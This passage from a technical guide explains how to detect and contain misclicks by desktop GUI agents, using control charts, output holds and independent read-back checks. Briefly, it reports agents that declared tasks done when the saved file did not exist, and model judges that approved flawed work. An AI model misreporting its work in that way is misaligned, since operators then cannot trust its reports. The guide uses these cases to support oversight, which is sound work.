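| | State exposure gap | 18% | The agent's own window caught its click |
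| Planning (104) | Progress check failure | 65% | Taking a screenshot closed a dropdown, so the agent kept reopening it |
| | Escalation boundary failure | 5% | An agent kept acting on a human-verification page until its steps ran out |
| | Context budget overflow | 48% | A tool sent a web page about four times too long for the model |
| Acting (82) | Tool schema mismatch | 63% | A missing comma between two coordinates crashed the agent |
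| | Parameter semantics error | 25% | A tool turned a 200-pixel scroll into 500 pixels |
| | Missing execution preconditions | 33% | An agent typed before activating the text field |
| Reporting back (61) | Temporal feedback mismatch | 20% | A tool reported success before the computer had redrawn the screen |
| | Lifecycle propagation failure | 58% | An agent pressed Escape and its own software took this as an order to stop |

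About 290 of the failures (86.6%) involved wrong behaviour. In 119 cases, more than a third of the total, there was no crash or stop to warn the user.

Several of the cases would leave a clear trace in the invoice agent's log. In UI-TARS-desktop, an agent from ByteDance, a small transparent status window stayed on top of the screen. The agent typed a WhatsApp message, but the status window intercepted the click meant for the send button, so the message was never sent. Grouping misclicks by the element hit would reveal this immediately. Clevrr-Computer, another desktop agent, gave its model a screen size of 1920 × 1080 regardless of the real size, which would produce the growing misses described above.

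In the agent cua, a tool reported a successful key press before the computer had redrawn the screen, so the next screenshot still showed the old screen. A model given an unchanged screen may well repeat an action that worked, and an invoice agent could save the same invoice twice. The log would contain two identical screenshots followed by a late change.

The most common pattern, found in 65% of applications, is a missing progress check, which explains why so many failures repeat within a task. The software doesn't compare the new screen with the previous one, so the agent continues until something else stops it.

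The percentages measure how widespread the mistakes are in the code, not how often failures happen in daily use. Searching every application for known mistakes also favours patterns that are easy to recognise. Most of these projects were less than a year old, so a mature commercial agent may do better.

Shao and colleagues also built MALVAGUARD, which checks an agent's source code before anyone runs it. Wherever the code handles a click, a screenshot or a reply from the model, MALVAGUARD looks for the matching safeguard, such as a limit on retries. On 20 other applications with 112 known defects, it reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real (57.3% precision and 76.8% recall).

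A team can probably accept false alarms at that rate, since it needs to read each warning only once. The missed defects are a bigger concern. The checker found every known defect in four patterns, including wrong parameters and malformed commands, but did less well on grounding errors, missing progress checks and actions taken too early. The safeguards against these defects often depend on several files, and the checker looks mainly at one place at a time. It also needs the source code, which users of commercial agents won't have.

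Some faults appear only in a particular application. Ying and colleagues found that certain lists on Android ignore simulated taps, so their agent uses the list item's own click command when a tap does nothing. In such a case, the log shows that clicks on one kind of control reach the right element but have no effect, while other controls respond normally.

The model's output can also contain text that the tool should have removed. WebFovea's model sometimes added a formatting marker to the end of its reply, and the tool typed the marker into search boxes. Each reply went back into the model's history, so the marker kept reappearing at later steps. This affected 15 of 305 runs. Of the 13 affected runs that could be scored, 12 failed. An operator can find this kind of error by searching for the same odd text in many fields.

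### When the page changes before the click

A click can also miss because the page changed after the screenshot. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the time between screenshot and action on ten OSWorld tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks are a small sample, and faster models will have shorter gaps, but a screen can change a lot in even three seconds.

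If a reminder window appeared at random once every ten minutes, it would fall inside about 1.1% of the gaps (6.51 ÷ 600). That is as large as the invoice agent's whole baseline misclick rate, although the reminder would cause a misclick only if it covered the target.

The simplest remedy is to check the screen again just before clicking. Xu's check takes a new screenshot and compares it with the old one, both around the planned click and across the rest of the screen, which adds less than 0.1 seconds. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check for web pages, which records changes to the page while the model is processing. The agent doesn't click if the page has changed, for example because an advertisement has loaded late and covered the link.

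A check like this can't detect a position that was wrong from the start, so it would pass every misclick on the tax dropdown. A moving banner could also make it cancel every click unless the operator excludes the banner from the comparison.

### What happens when the agent looks again

Cancelling a click leaves the question of what to do next. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, built a test bed called ChronotopeGym to compare the options. They record when the screen changes, when the agent receives a new view of it, when the agent commits to an action and when the application receives that action. An agent can fail in four ways:

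- It misses a change because the evidence disappears before the next screenshot.
- It acts on an old screenshot although a newer one has arrived.
- It commits to the right action, but the screen changes before the application receives it.
- It responds after the opportunity has gone.

The test bed runs each task under three conditions. In Paused, the task waits while the agent thinks. In Live, the task continues. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as in Live, but a response that was right at the start still counts as correct. An agent that succeeds in Replay but fails in Live can therefore handle the changing screenshots, and fails because the task has moved on by the time it responds.

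The five tasks are clicking a notification before it disappears, clicking a moving balloon, typing a code that expires, clicking a button that a banner pushes down, and following a trading signal that reverses. With Qwen3.8-27B, success on the balloon and trading tasks fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live, even though the agent met the deadline. The agent failed every Live trial of the notification task because it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification lasted 4 seconds.

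Chen and Wang then compared three responses to a change. The agent could keep its original action, restart the model with a new screenshot, or update only the click position or typed code without calling the model again. The table gives successes out of 100 trials.

| Task | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 1 pixel a second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
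| Balloon moves at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button once | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

Restarting made things worse at 2 pixels a second, because the extra model call gave the balloon time to move out of reach. It worked well when the screen changed once and then stayed still, as most business forms do. For the invoice agent, taking a new screenshot and calling the model again is probably good enough, and adds a few seconds only to clicks where something has moved.

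Updating took about a thousandth of a second, but Chen and Wang wrote the updates separately for each task. An update also can't help when the action is no longer right, such as when the trading signal reverses. If a duplicate-invoice warning appears over the Save button, the agent should reconsider whether to save before it clicks Save in a new place.

An operator can use the comparison between Paused and Live to test for a timing fault. If the agent hits the target on a frozen copy of the page but misses it on the live one, the page is probably changing before the click. If it misses on both, timing isn't the main cause.

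### From trace to remedy

The causes below are the first to check. Two faults can occur together, so the operator should count the signature again after each repair.

| Trace in the log | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on all sides of the target, mostly on small controls | Imprecise clicking | Enlarge that part of the screenshot, or select elements by name |
| Every click off by the same distance in the same direction | Offset | Correct the starting point of the coordinates and test with known markers |
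| Misses that grow across the screen, or an outer band with no clicks | Wrong scaling | Measure the real screen size at run time and resize screenshots before sending them |
| Many clicks on exactly the same pixel, whatever the target | Default value from the model or tool | Reject that value and record an error |
| Clicks meant for different elements all received by one window | Pop-up, or the agent's own overlay | Move or hide the window, and check which window is on top before clicking |
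| One field's clicks landing on a neighbouring option, other fields normal | Model misplaces a small or similar-looking option | Select the option by its exact name and read the field back |
| Misclicks mainly after long gaps, with changes since the screenshot | Page moved before the click | Compare the screen again just before clicking, and ask the model again if it has changed |
| Unchanged screenshot, a late change, then a repeated action | Tool reports success too early | Wait for the screen to settle before taking the next screenshot |
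| The same action repeated on an unchanged screen | No progress check | Limit retries and make the agent change its method |
| Clicks reach the right element on one kind of control but do nothing | Application ignores simulated clicks | Use the control's own click command |
| The same odd text in many fields | Formatting marker in the model's output | Remove it before typing and before saving the reply to the history |
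| Failures in only one of two versions running side by side | Change to the model or prompt | Return to the earlier version while looking for the fault |

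## Setting an alarm that sounds in time

Grouping a full day's misclicks by signature reveals the failing tax dropdown, but by then the invented company has 240 wrong invoices in its ledger. An alarm that checks each click as it happens can sound much sooner. Its detection delay is the number of clicks or records between the start of a failure and the alarm. A more sensitive alarm has a shorter delay but goes off more often when nothing has changed, and staff soon stop responding to an alarm that is usually false.

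### Measuring the baseline

The operator first needs a baseline for each element, taken from a period when an audit found the agent working normally. The period should cover whole weeks, and include a month-end if the work changes then.

The precision of a baseline depends mostly on how many misclicks it contains. The table shows what the company would learn about the tax dropdown with 400 uses a day and a misclick rate of 1%. The method for calculating a 95% confidence interval produces intervals that contain the true rate 95% of the time.

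| Period | Uses | Misclicks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 400 | 4 | 0.3% to 2.5% |
| 1 working week | 2,000 | 20 | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 5 working weeks | 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Estimating the misclick rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 100 misclicks. At a 1% misclick rate, an element used 40 times a day would take 250 working days to produce that many. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013) warn in *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* that when errors are rare, an accurate baseline may need an unrealistically large sample.

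Sometimes the sample contains no misclicks. After 300 clean uses, the true rate is probably below 1%, but it isn't zero, and an alarm built on a baseline of zero would go off at the first misclick. Lee and colleagues recommend a Bayes estimator, which combines the data with the operator's prior belief. If the operator expects a 1% rate and gives that belief the weight of 100 uses, it counts as 1 misclick in 100 uses. Adding the 300 clean uses brings the estimate to 1 in 400, or 0.25%.

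### When to measure it again

A new model, a new prompt or a redesigned site can make the old baseline wrong. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then used it on another, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy Llama runs and barely separated failed runs from healthy ones. After recalibration on Llama, it separated them fairly well. The monitor used the agent's text, tool calls and timing instead of its clicks, so the 75% figure won't carry over to misclicks, but a click baseline can also become wrong when the model changes.

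Changes in the mix of work can also affect the rate of false alarms. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, ran more than 100,000 scenarios on heart surgery data and found that a change in the mix of patients had a considerable effect on false alarms. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* tested a chart that assumed a constant baseline and was designed to give one false alarm per 400 normal cases. In simulations where the baseline varied, the chart gave one per 267 in one setting and one per 443 in another. An invoice agent that receives more scanned or handwritten invoices at month-end may need a separate baseline for those days.

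If the company takes its new baseline from the week after the redesign, a 60% failure rate on the tax dropdown will count as normal and the alarm will never sound. The failure rate will also come to count as normal if the baseline updates every night from the past few days' clicks. The company should keep the old baseline until auditors have checked a sample of clicks on the new page.

### Daily thresholds and control charts

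The simplest alarm is a fixed threshold on the daily rate, such as 2% of all clicks. After the redesign the overall rate is 2.18%, so this alarm would sound on Monday evening. It would miss the same failure on a rarely used dropdown. A fixed threshold also ignores volume. Chance alone would push the rate above 2% on about 8% of quiet days with 100 clicks.

A control chart for proportions, or p chart, adjusts the threshold to the number of clicks *n*. Its usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the baseline *p*₀:

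upper limit = *p*₀ + 3 × √(*p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀) ÷ *n*)

With a baseline misclick rate of 1%, the limit is 1.21% for 20,000 clicks a day. For the tax dropdown's 400 uses it is 2.5%, so the alarm sounds at 10 misclicks. A busy Monday and a slow Friday can go on the same chart because the groups can differ in size, as they do in the worked example in *7.4.1 P Chart*, a guide to statistics software.

The three-standard-deviation rule assumes that daily counts follow a bell curve, but they don't when the expected count is only 4. Under a bell curve, the dropdown would trigger a false alarm once in 740 days, but the exact figure is about once in 130. *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* states that the p chart is not effective when the error rate is small.

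The larger drawback is that a daily chart cannot sound an alarm before the end of the day, however bad the failure. Smaller batches shorten the wait, and a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids batches by updating a score after every click. In 1999 Reynolds and Stoumbos found that a CUSUM chart of individual yes-or-no results detects a change substantially faster than a p chart.

Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, give figures for a baseline error rate of 1%. They set every chart to give about one false alarm per 17,000 observations and assumed that errors cluster slightly. The p chart used batches of 100 and signalled at 5 errors. The table gives the average number of observations between a rise in the error rate and the alarm. The CUSUM in the table is tuned to detect a rise to 4%.

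| New error rate | p chart | p chart that signals at the fifth error | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,679 | 1,658 | 1,102 |
| 4% | 281 | 255 | 195 |
| 10% | 96 | 57 | 51 |
| 20% | 71 | 25 | 23 |
| 50% | 57 | 10 | 9 |

For a severe failure, most of the gain comes from checking before the batch ends, so a simple counter can work quite well. If the invoice agent works eight hours a day, it uses the tax dropdown 50 times an hour. An alarm at the fifth misclick within an hour would catch the 60% failure after about 8 uses, or 42 invoices, and would almost never go off by chance. The CUSUM is clearly better for smaller rises, which the p chart takes about 50% longer to detect.

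### The CUSUM rule

The operator chooses two rates. One is the baseline, *p*₀, and the other is *p*₁, a failure rate that the alarm should detect quickly. The score starts at zero and changes after every use of the element:

- After a misclick, add ln(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀), which is positive.
- After a correct click, add ln((1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)), which is negative. If the score would fall below zero, set it to zero.

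The alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen level. Here "ln" is the natural logarithm.

The tax dropdown example uses *p*₀ = 1% and *p*₁ = 20%. A misclick is 20 times as likely on a failing dropdown as on a healthy one, and ln 20 is 3.00. A correct click is only 0.81 times as likely, and ln 0.81 is −0.21. Adding the logarithms multiplies the ratios, so the score measures how much better the recent clicks fit a failure than normal work. At a score of 5, those clicks are about 150 times as likely on a failing dropdown as on a healthy one.

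The floor at zero keeps old successes from hiding a new failure. Without it, a day of 400 correct clicks would lower the score to −85, and the agent would then have to make 29 misclicks to bring the score back to zero.

E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM in 1954, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is the best procedure of its kind for detecting a change to the chosen *p*₁. Mousavi and Reynolds say the choice needn't be exact. Lowering *p*₁ makes the chart detect small rises sooner but large rises later.

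### The tax dropdown, worked through

The invented clicks below follow the redesign.

| Use of the dropdown | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 |
| 2 | Misclick | 3.00 |
| 3 | Correct | 2.79 |
| 4 | Misclick | 5.79 |
| 5 | Correct | 5.58 |
| 6 | Misclick | 8.58 |

With an alarm level of 5, two misclicks trigger the alarm if no more than four correct clicks separate them. At a level of 7.5, it takes three misclicks. The next table gives averages for both levels, calculated from the rule assuming that clicks are independent.

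| | Alarm at 5 | Alarm at 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses between false alarms | 2,000 | 28,000 |
| Working days between false alarms | 5 | 70 |
| Uses to detect a 5% failure rate | 93 | 230 |
| Uses to detect a 20% failure rate | 12 | 18 |
| Uses to detect a 60% failure rate | 3.3 | 5 |

One invoice in five needs the dropdown, so 3.3 uses is about 17 invoices and 5 uses is 25. The company would have two wrong invoices at the lower level and three at the higher, compared with 240 for an alarm that sounds at the end of the day. The higher level is worth one extra wrong invoice because it reduces false alarms from one a week to one every three months. The choice is harder for a mild failure, because at a 5% failure rate the alarm takes about 1,150 invoices to sound at the higher level, instead of 460 at the lower.

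These figures depend heavily on the baseline. If the dropdown's true rate is 2% and the company has assumed 1%, an alarm set at 5 goes off falsely every 510 uses instead of every 2,000. A baseline from a single day could easily be that far off, since its interval runs from 0.3% to 2.5%.

*Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* tabulates recommended settings for baselines from 4% down to 0.1%, so operators with other baselines don't have to work out the levels themselves. The geometric CUSUM counts the clicks from one misclick to the next, and Saccucci and colleagues confirm that it gives the same alarms as the click-by-click version when their settings match. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a free package, written for hospital data, that builds the click-by-click chart.

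### One chart for all clicks

A single chart for the whole agent would be less work. With *p*₀ = 1% and *p*₁ = 2.18%, the steps are +0.779 and −0.012. After the redesign, the average step is:

0.0218 × 0.779 − 0.9782 × 0.012 = 0.0053 per click

As a first approximation, a score that rises by 0.0053 per click reaches 5 after about 950 clicks, or 95 invoices. About 11 of those invoices would have the wrong tax rate. This chart would also raise a false alarm roughly every 45,000 clicks, or a little over two days. It's therefore slower and less reliable than the dropdown's own chart.

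If the agent used the dropdown only 40 times a day, the chart for all clicks would be almost useless. The overall rate would be about 1.1%, so the average step would still be negative and the score would keep falling back to zero. Dubey found the same dilution with other agent signals and solved it by running a separate CUSUM for each group of signals and basing the alarm on the highest score.

### Allowing for verifier errors

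All of these figures assume that the company knows for certain which clicks missed. If the chart relies on the company's imperfect verifier instead, it has to use the flagged rates for *p*₀ and *p*₁:

- At the baseline of 1%, the verifier flags 2.68% of clicks, as before.
- At a true rate of 20%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it flags 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 15.6%.

The steps become ln(15.6 ÷ 2.68) = +1.76 for a flagged click and ln(84.4 ÷ 97.32) = −0.14 for an unflagged one. Each flag now adds less to the score because it may be a mistake. Reaching the alarm threshold of 5 takes at least three flags and usually four. The verifier flags 42.8% of clicks during the 60% failure, so the alarm sounds after about 8.4 uses, or 42 invoices, and about five of those invoices are wrong. False alarms occur roughly once every 3,100 uses.

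If the company kept the original steps of +3.00 and −0.21 and applied them to the verifier's flags, the chart would give a false alarm every 290 uses, more than once a day on this one element. No choice of steps helps if the verifier can't detect the error at all, because the score then stays near zero.

### Watching hundreds of elements

The company doesn't know in advance which element will fail, so it needs a chart for each one. Suppose it has 300 charts, all with a baseline of 1% and an alarm threshold of 5. Each click is recorded on one chart, and each chart gives a false alarm about once every 2,000 clicks it records. At 20,000 clicks a day, the company gets about 10 false alarms daily. Splitting the same clicks among 600 charts would hardly change that total, because it depends on the number of clicks.

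| Alarm level on every chart | Misclicks needed | False alarms across all charts | Invoices before the 60% failure is detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 a day | 17 |
| 7.5 | 3 | About 7 every 10 days | 25 |
| 10 | 4 | About 1 every 3 weeks | 33 |

Raising the level enough to require one more misclick makes false alarms well over ten times rarer and delays detection of a severe failure by only eight invoices. Mild failures take much longer to detect at higher levels, so there is a case for using two levels. When the score reaches 5, someone looks at the two or three screenshots behind it, which should take about a minute. The agent stops if the score reaches 10.

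A standard approach is to sound the alarm when any one chart reaches its level. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), which gives each member of a rating network its own chart, cites earlier work showing that the CUSUM keeps its theoretical guarantees under such a rule. Running many charts is also practical. The chemical company DuPont ran more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day, according to Saccucci and colleagues.

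Separate charts for each intended element can be slow to detect a fault that slightly affects many elements, such as a notification that covers a row of buttons. The company should therefore also keep the chart for all clicks and add charts for the elements that receive the misdirected clicks. These extra charts count some clicks twice, so they add false alarms.

### Elements the agent rarely uses

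A CUSUM measures time in uses, so if only one invoice in 50 needed the tax dropdown, the alarm would still come after about 3.3 uses and two wrong entries. The agent would reach that point after 167 invoices, well within a morning. Mousavi and Reynolds' batches of 100 uses would take two and a half days to fill.

For an element that the agent uses once a week, the same 3.3 uses take more than three weeks, and the company won't have a usable baseline for it either. The company can pool similar elements, such as every dropdown on the supplier pages, and give them a shared baseline. This works if they are likely to fail together, but it again dilutes a fault in just one of them. For an important field, such as a supplier's bank details, having a person check every entry is safer than relying on a chart.

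Lee and colleagues also suggest monitoring a continuous measurement when errors are too rare to count. For clicks, the obvious choice is the distance from the centre of the target. If clicks on a 40-pixel button normally land within 3 pixels of its centre and start landing 15 pixels to the left, they all still hit the button, but a handful of them is enough to show that something has changed. This method would also detect the tax dropdown failure, since those clicks land 24 pixels from their target.

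### Errors that come in bursts

The false-alarm figures assume that one misclick doesn't make the next more likely, which isn't true when agents retry. If an agent misses a small icon, retries and misses again, those two misclicks in a row are enough to set off an alarm at 5.

Mousavi and Reynolds measured how correlation between neighbouring observations affects a CUSUM designed for a baseline error rate of 1% and tuned to detect 2.5%. With independent errors, it gave a false alarm every 29,249 observations. This fell to 12,661 with a correlation of 0.10, and to 6,988 with 0.20. At a correlation of 0.10, an observation straight after an error has a 10.9% chance of also being an error, compared with 1% if errors are independent. For the tax dropdown with an alarm at 5, the same correlation would cause a false alarm about every 800 uses, or every two days instead of every five.

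The easiest fix is to count only the first attempt on each element in each invoice. This removes retries from the chart but keeps every click on the tax dropdown, where the agent clicks once and moves on.

A slow server, for example, can also cause bursts by making several invoices in a row go wrong. For such bursts, Mousavi and Reynolds built a CUSUM whose steps depend on the previous result. With the tax dropdown's rates and a correlation of 0.10, a misclick after a correct click would still add 3.00, but a misclick after another misclick would add only 0.94. At a correlation of 0.20, their CUSUM detected a rise from 1% to 2% in 1,107 observations on average, while the ordinary CUSUM took 1,499 with the same rate of false alarms. For a jump to 50%, the ordinary CUSUM was faster, at 11.6 observations against 15.1. An operator who mainly fears sudden, severe failures can keep the ordinary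 CUSUM and raise its alarm level.

The company can use past logs to decide how far to raise the alarm level. Dubey set alarm levels from the highest scores that healthy runs reached. Similarly, the company can run a month of healthy clicks through the chart in their original order, bursts included, and count how often the score would have reached 5 or 7.5. A month holds only about 8,000 uses of the dropdown, which is enough to test a claim of one false alarm per 2,000 uses but not one per 28,000.

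### Restarting the chart after a repair

After repairing the dropdown, the company has to reset the score. Saccucci and colleagues recommend restarting at half the alarm level instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. With an alarm at 7.5, the score restarts at 3.75, and two misclicks close together are enough to set off the alarm, instead of the three needed from zero. If the dropdown is still failing 60% of the time, the company finds out after about 17 invoices instead of 25. If the repair did work, the score drops to zero after about 18 correct clicks, and the chart then works as before.

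## Keeping wrong entries out of the output

Even an alarm that sounds after 25 invoices leaves the invented company with about three wrong ones. They do little harm as long as nobody has acted on them. The number to keep small is therefore the number of wrong records released, meaning those that reach a system or person that will act on them:

wrong records released = records released before the alarm × share of them that are wrong

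A faster alarm and an output hold both reduce the first term. The hold keeps finished records out of the final system until the alarm has had time to sound. Checking each record reduces the second term. The table applies the formula to the failing tax dropdown, which makes 12% of invoices wrong.

| Set-up | Invoices released before the alarm | Wrong invoices released |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices until Friday evening | 10,000 | 1,200 |
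| Alarm at the end of the day | 2,000 | 240 |
| Alarm at the end of the day, and a check that stops 95% of wrong invoices | about 1,770 | 12 |
| Alarm that updates after every click | 25 | 3 |
| The same alarm, and a hold of 60 invoices | almost always 0 | almost always 0 |

### How long to hold

The simplest way to hold back entries is to have the agent save each invoice as a draft. A separate program then posts the draft to the ledger once the agent has entered 60 more invoices without an alarm.

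Suppose the alarm needs three errors. The hold fails only if the first 60 invoices after the redesign contain two errors or fewer:

0.88^60 + 60 × 0.12 × 0.88^59 + 1,770 × 0.12² × 0.88^58 = 2.0%

(There are 1,770 ways to choose two invoices out of 60.) So the probability of at least three errors is 98% within 60 invoices and over 99.9% within 100. The three errors must also be fairly close together to trigger the CUSUM chart's alarm, but at this failure rate they nearly always are. When a hold of 60 fails, it releases about ten invoices on average before the alarm, most of them correct.

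If the agent enters 2,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, or 250 an hour, holding 60 invoices delays each one by about 14 minutes. Less favorable cases need longer holds.

| Failure of the tax dropdown | What the alarm needs | Hold for a 98% chance of catching it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice in five uses it, and the company knows every misclick | 3 misclicks | 60 invoices | 14 minutes |
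| The same, but the company relies on its imperfect verifier | 4 flags | About 100 invoices | 24 minutes |
| One invoice in 50 uses it, and the company knows every misclick | 3 misclicks | About 630 invoices | 2.5 hours |

Infrequent failures are harder to hold back. If only 5% of the dropdown's uses fail, the alarm takes about 1,150 invoices on average to go off, so even a full-day hold would let some of these failures through.

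Holding an invoice for 24 minutes does almost no harm if it is due in 30 days. But if the alarm is fast, the hold prevents only three wrong invoices per severe failure. The hold is more useful when the alarm is slow, or when another system acts on new records within minutes. It also gives slower checks time to run. However, each false alarm delays everything in the queue until someone has reviewed the alarm.

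The hold should be measured in later invoices rather than minutes, because the company learns very little from half an hour in which the agent enters five invoices. The last 60 invoices on Friday would then wait until Monday, unless someone checks them by hand.

Medical laboratories use a similar hold. *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* describes "bracketed" quality control, in which a laboratory reports no patient results until the next scheduled control measurement has passed. *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* explains that without the bracket, a fault that begins between two controls can go undetected while wrong results reach patients.

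A company could copy this by giving the agent three test invoices with known answers after every batch, each needing a tax rate. Because the tax dropdown still works 40% of the time, one invoice would catch the failure with a probability of only 60%. Three would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

### When a hold is impossible

Some actions, such as sending a payment or a message, take effect as soon as the agent clicks the last button. Others can fail if they are delayed. For example, a booking may no longer be available half an hour later.

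In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. The earlier state must be fully recorded, whoever acted must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. A draft invoice can meet all three, but a sent email fails the last, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

They rate actions on a scale from R0, for read-only actions, to R4, which includes anything delivered to outsiders. Of the 203 tools in their registry that do more than read, 115 are rated R4. These ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and only 75 of the draft ratings matched the reviewed ones. An operator is probably better off rating the few actions its own agent performs than relying on a general list.

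*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends classifying actions before deployment as reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. The harder an action is to repair, the more review it should get before the agent carries it out.

The operator can often delay the irreversible step. For example, the agent can prepare payments to be sent together at four o'clock, or leave messages in the drafts folder. If an action can't wait, a person has to approve it or it has to pass a strict check before the final click.

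### Reading the saved value back

An agent's own report of success is weak evidence that it saved the right record. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that used only the screen with agents that used a set of prepared commands for each program. Both attempted the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting states and automatic checks of the final state. The best screen-only agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of tasks. The best command-line agent passed 48.2%, which rose to 69.3% after the researchers used the automatic checks to find and fill gaps in its commands.

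The screen-only agents repeatedly showed what Zhou and colleagues call a "self-checking and verification gap". In one task, an agent had to add three labels to a recording in Audacity, an audio editor, then save the project and export the labels to a text file. It placed all three labels correctly, used an export dialog and declared the task done, but the text file did not exist. The researchers don't report how common this problem was, because they counted each case under the navigation or workflow error that accompanied it.

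Telling the agent how to save properly may not help much. On 176 of the tasks, GPT-5.4 received instructions that spelled out menu paths, confirmations, and save and export steps. Its average completion time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task.

The operator should therefore read the saved value back by a different route from the one the agent used to write it. If the agent typed into a form, a program can read the value from an export, a report or a read-only database connection. Even old accounting software without an API can often export a list.

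*OpenComputer* compared two automatic methods with human verdicts on 120 completed tasks. Programs that read the application's state agreed with people on 113 tasks, while a model that looked at screenshots and the agent's log agreed on 95. Many mistakes are tiny on screen. For example, two values typed into one spreadsheet cell can look much like two values in neighbouring cells.

The checking programs also need testing. Out of 450 trial tasks, the researchers found 76 in which disagreements came from errors in the checking programs. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of these.

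The check must also read the field the task is supposed to change. In *GUI vs. CLI*, a command-line agent had to change Audacity's default sample format. It changed a setting with a plausible name instead of the correct one. A check that read that setting would have missed the error.

For the invoice agent, the program should compare the exported tax rate with the rate on the supplier's invoice rather than with the rate the agent said it would enter, so that it also catches misread invoices. Some suppliers send electronic invoices that contain the rate as data, which makes the comparison easy. For scanned invoices, a person or another model has to read the rate first.

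### Comparing totals and entering records twice

Checking totals takes less work because most invoices already state one. The company can compare it with the ledger's total for every invoice. Suppose an invoice is for £1,000 before tax, at a rate of 20%. The supplier's total is £1,200, but if the agent selects 5%, the ledger's total is £1,050.

It can also compare totals for whole batches. A batch of 50 would contain about six such errors, and if each invoice were for £1,000, the ledger would be £900 short. The shortfall shows that something is wrong, but not which invoices to correct. Scattered errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, and comparing totals won't find a wrong date or supplier.

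Double entry means entering the same record twice and comparing the results. Using the same agent for both is tempting, but it works badly for a recurring failure. If each attempt at the tax dropdown independently fails 60% of the time, the result is:

- both correct in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases
- one correct and one wrong in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%
- both wrong in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

Both wrong entries will usually show the same neighbouring rate, so the comparison passes more than a third of these invoices with the wrong rate. A person doing the second entry would catch nearly all the errors, but can't retype 2,000 invoices a day. If staff retype a random 5%, they will find the first wrong tax rate after the agent has processed about 167 invoices on average (1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.12)), which takes 40 minutes. This is a useful backup for the alarm, especially if the verifier can't detect the error, but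 it corrects only one wrong invoice in 20.

### Why a second look can repeat the error

The easiest check to build is to show the agent's final screenshot to the same model and ask whether the record is correct, but a model that misread a blurred 20% as 5% may well do so again.

Suppose the agent misreads something on 1% of invoices, or 20 a day. An independent check that misses one error in ten lets two wrong invoices through each day, while a check that repeats the agent's mistake 80% of the time lets 16 through.

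Having a different model check the agent's work doesn't ensure that errors are caught. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested models from more than 13 families as judges of agents' work on websites, desktops and robot simulations. Even when the agent used a different model from the judge, the judges tended to approve flawed work and sometimes caught only half of the failures. Models newer than these 2025 ones may be stricter.

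Their remedy was to have the judge describe what success should look like before it saw what the agent had done, and then judge the work against that description. This improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points.

For an invoice, the company can go further by having a model read the tax rate from the original document without seeing the ledger entry, then using a simple rule to compare the two values. This prevents the model from just agreeing with the entry. The model can still misread the document, so it is worth using a different model or a sharper image of the invoice.

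### What to do after the alarm

When the alarm for the tax dropdown sounds, the company should:

1. Stop the affected kind of task. Invoices that need a tax rate wait, while the other 1,600 a day continue. If the cause could affect the whole page, the company should stop everything that uses that page.
2. Mark every invoice of that kind since the last known good one, whether it is still on hold or already in the ledger.
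3. Find the first error.
4. Repair the cause and correct the wrong invoices.
5. Replay a test set through the repaired agent.
6. Release the held invoices, then restart the stopped task.

The last known good invoice is the last one that an independent check confirmed, which may be much earlier than the alarm. Similarly, according to *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories*, laboratories should stop publishing results after a proven error and estimate how it affected results they have already published. For the company, estimating the effect means finding out whether anyone has already paid a supplier or filed a tax return using the wrong figures.

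If the company can export the ledger, it can find the first error by comparing every marked invoice with its source. If someone has to check by hand, they can start in the middle of the marked period and keep halving it. A single correct invoice doesn't show that the failure had not yet begun, because 40% of uses still succeed. Checking five in a row is safer, since after the failure begins all five would be correct only about 1% of the time (0.4^5). For a week with 2,000 uses of the dropdown, this takes roughly nine groups of five, or 45 invoices.

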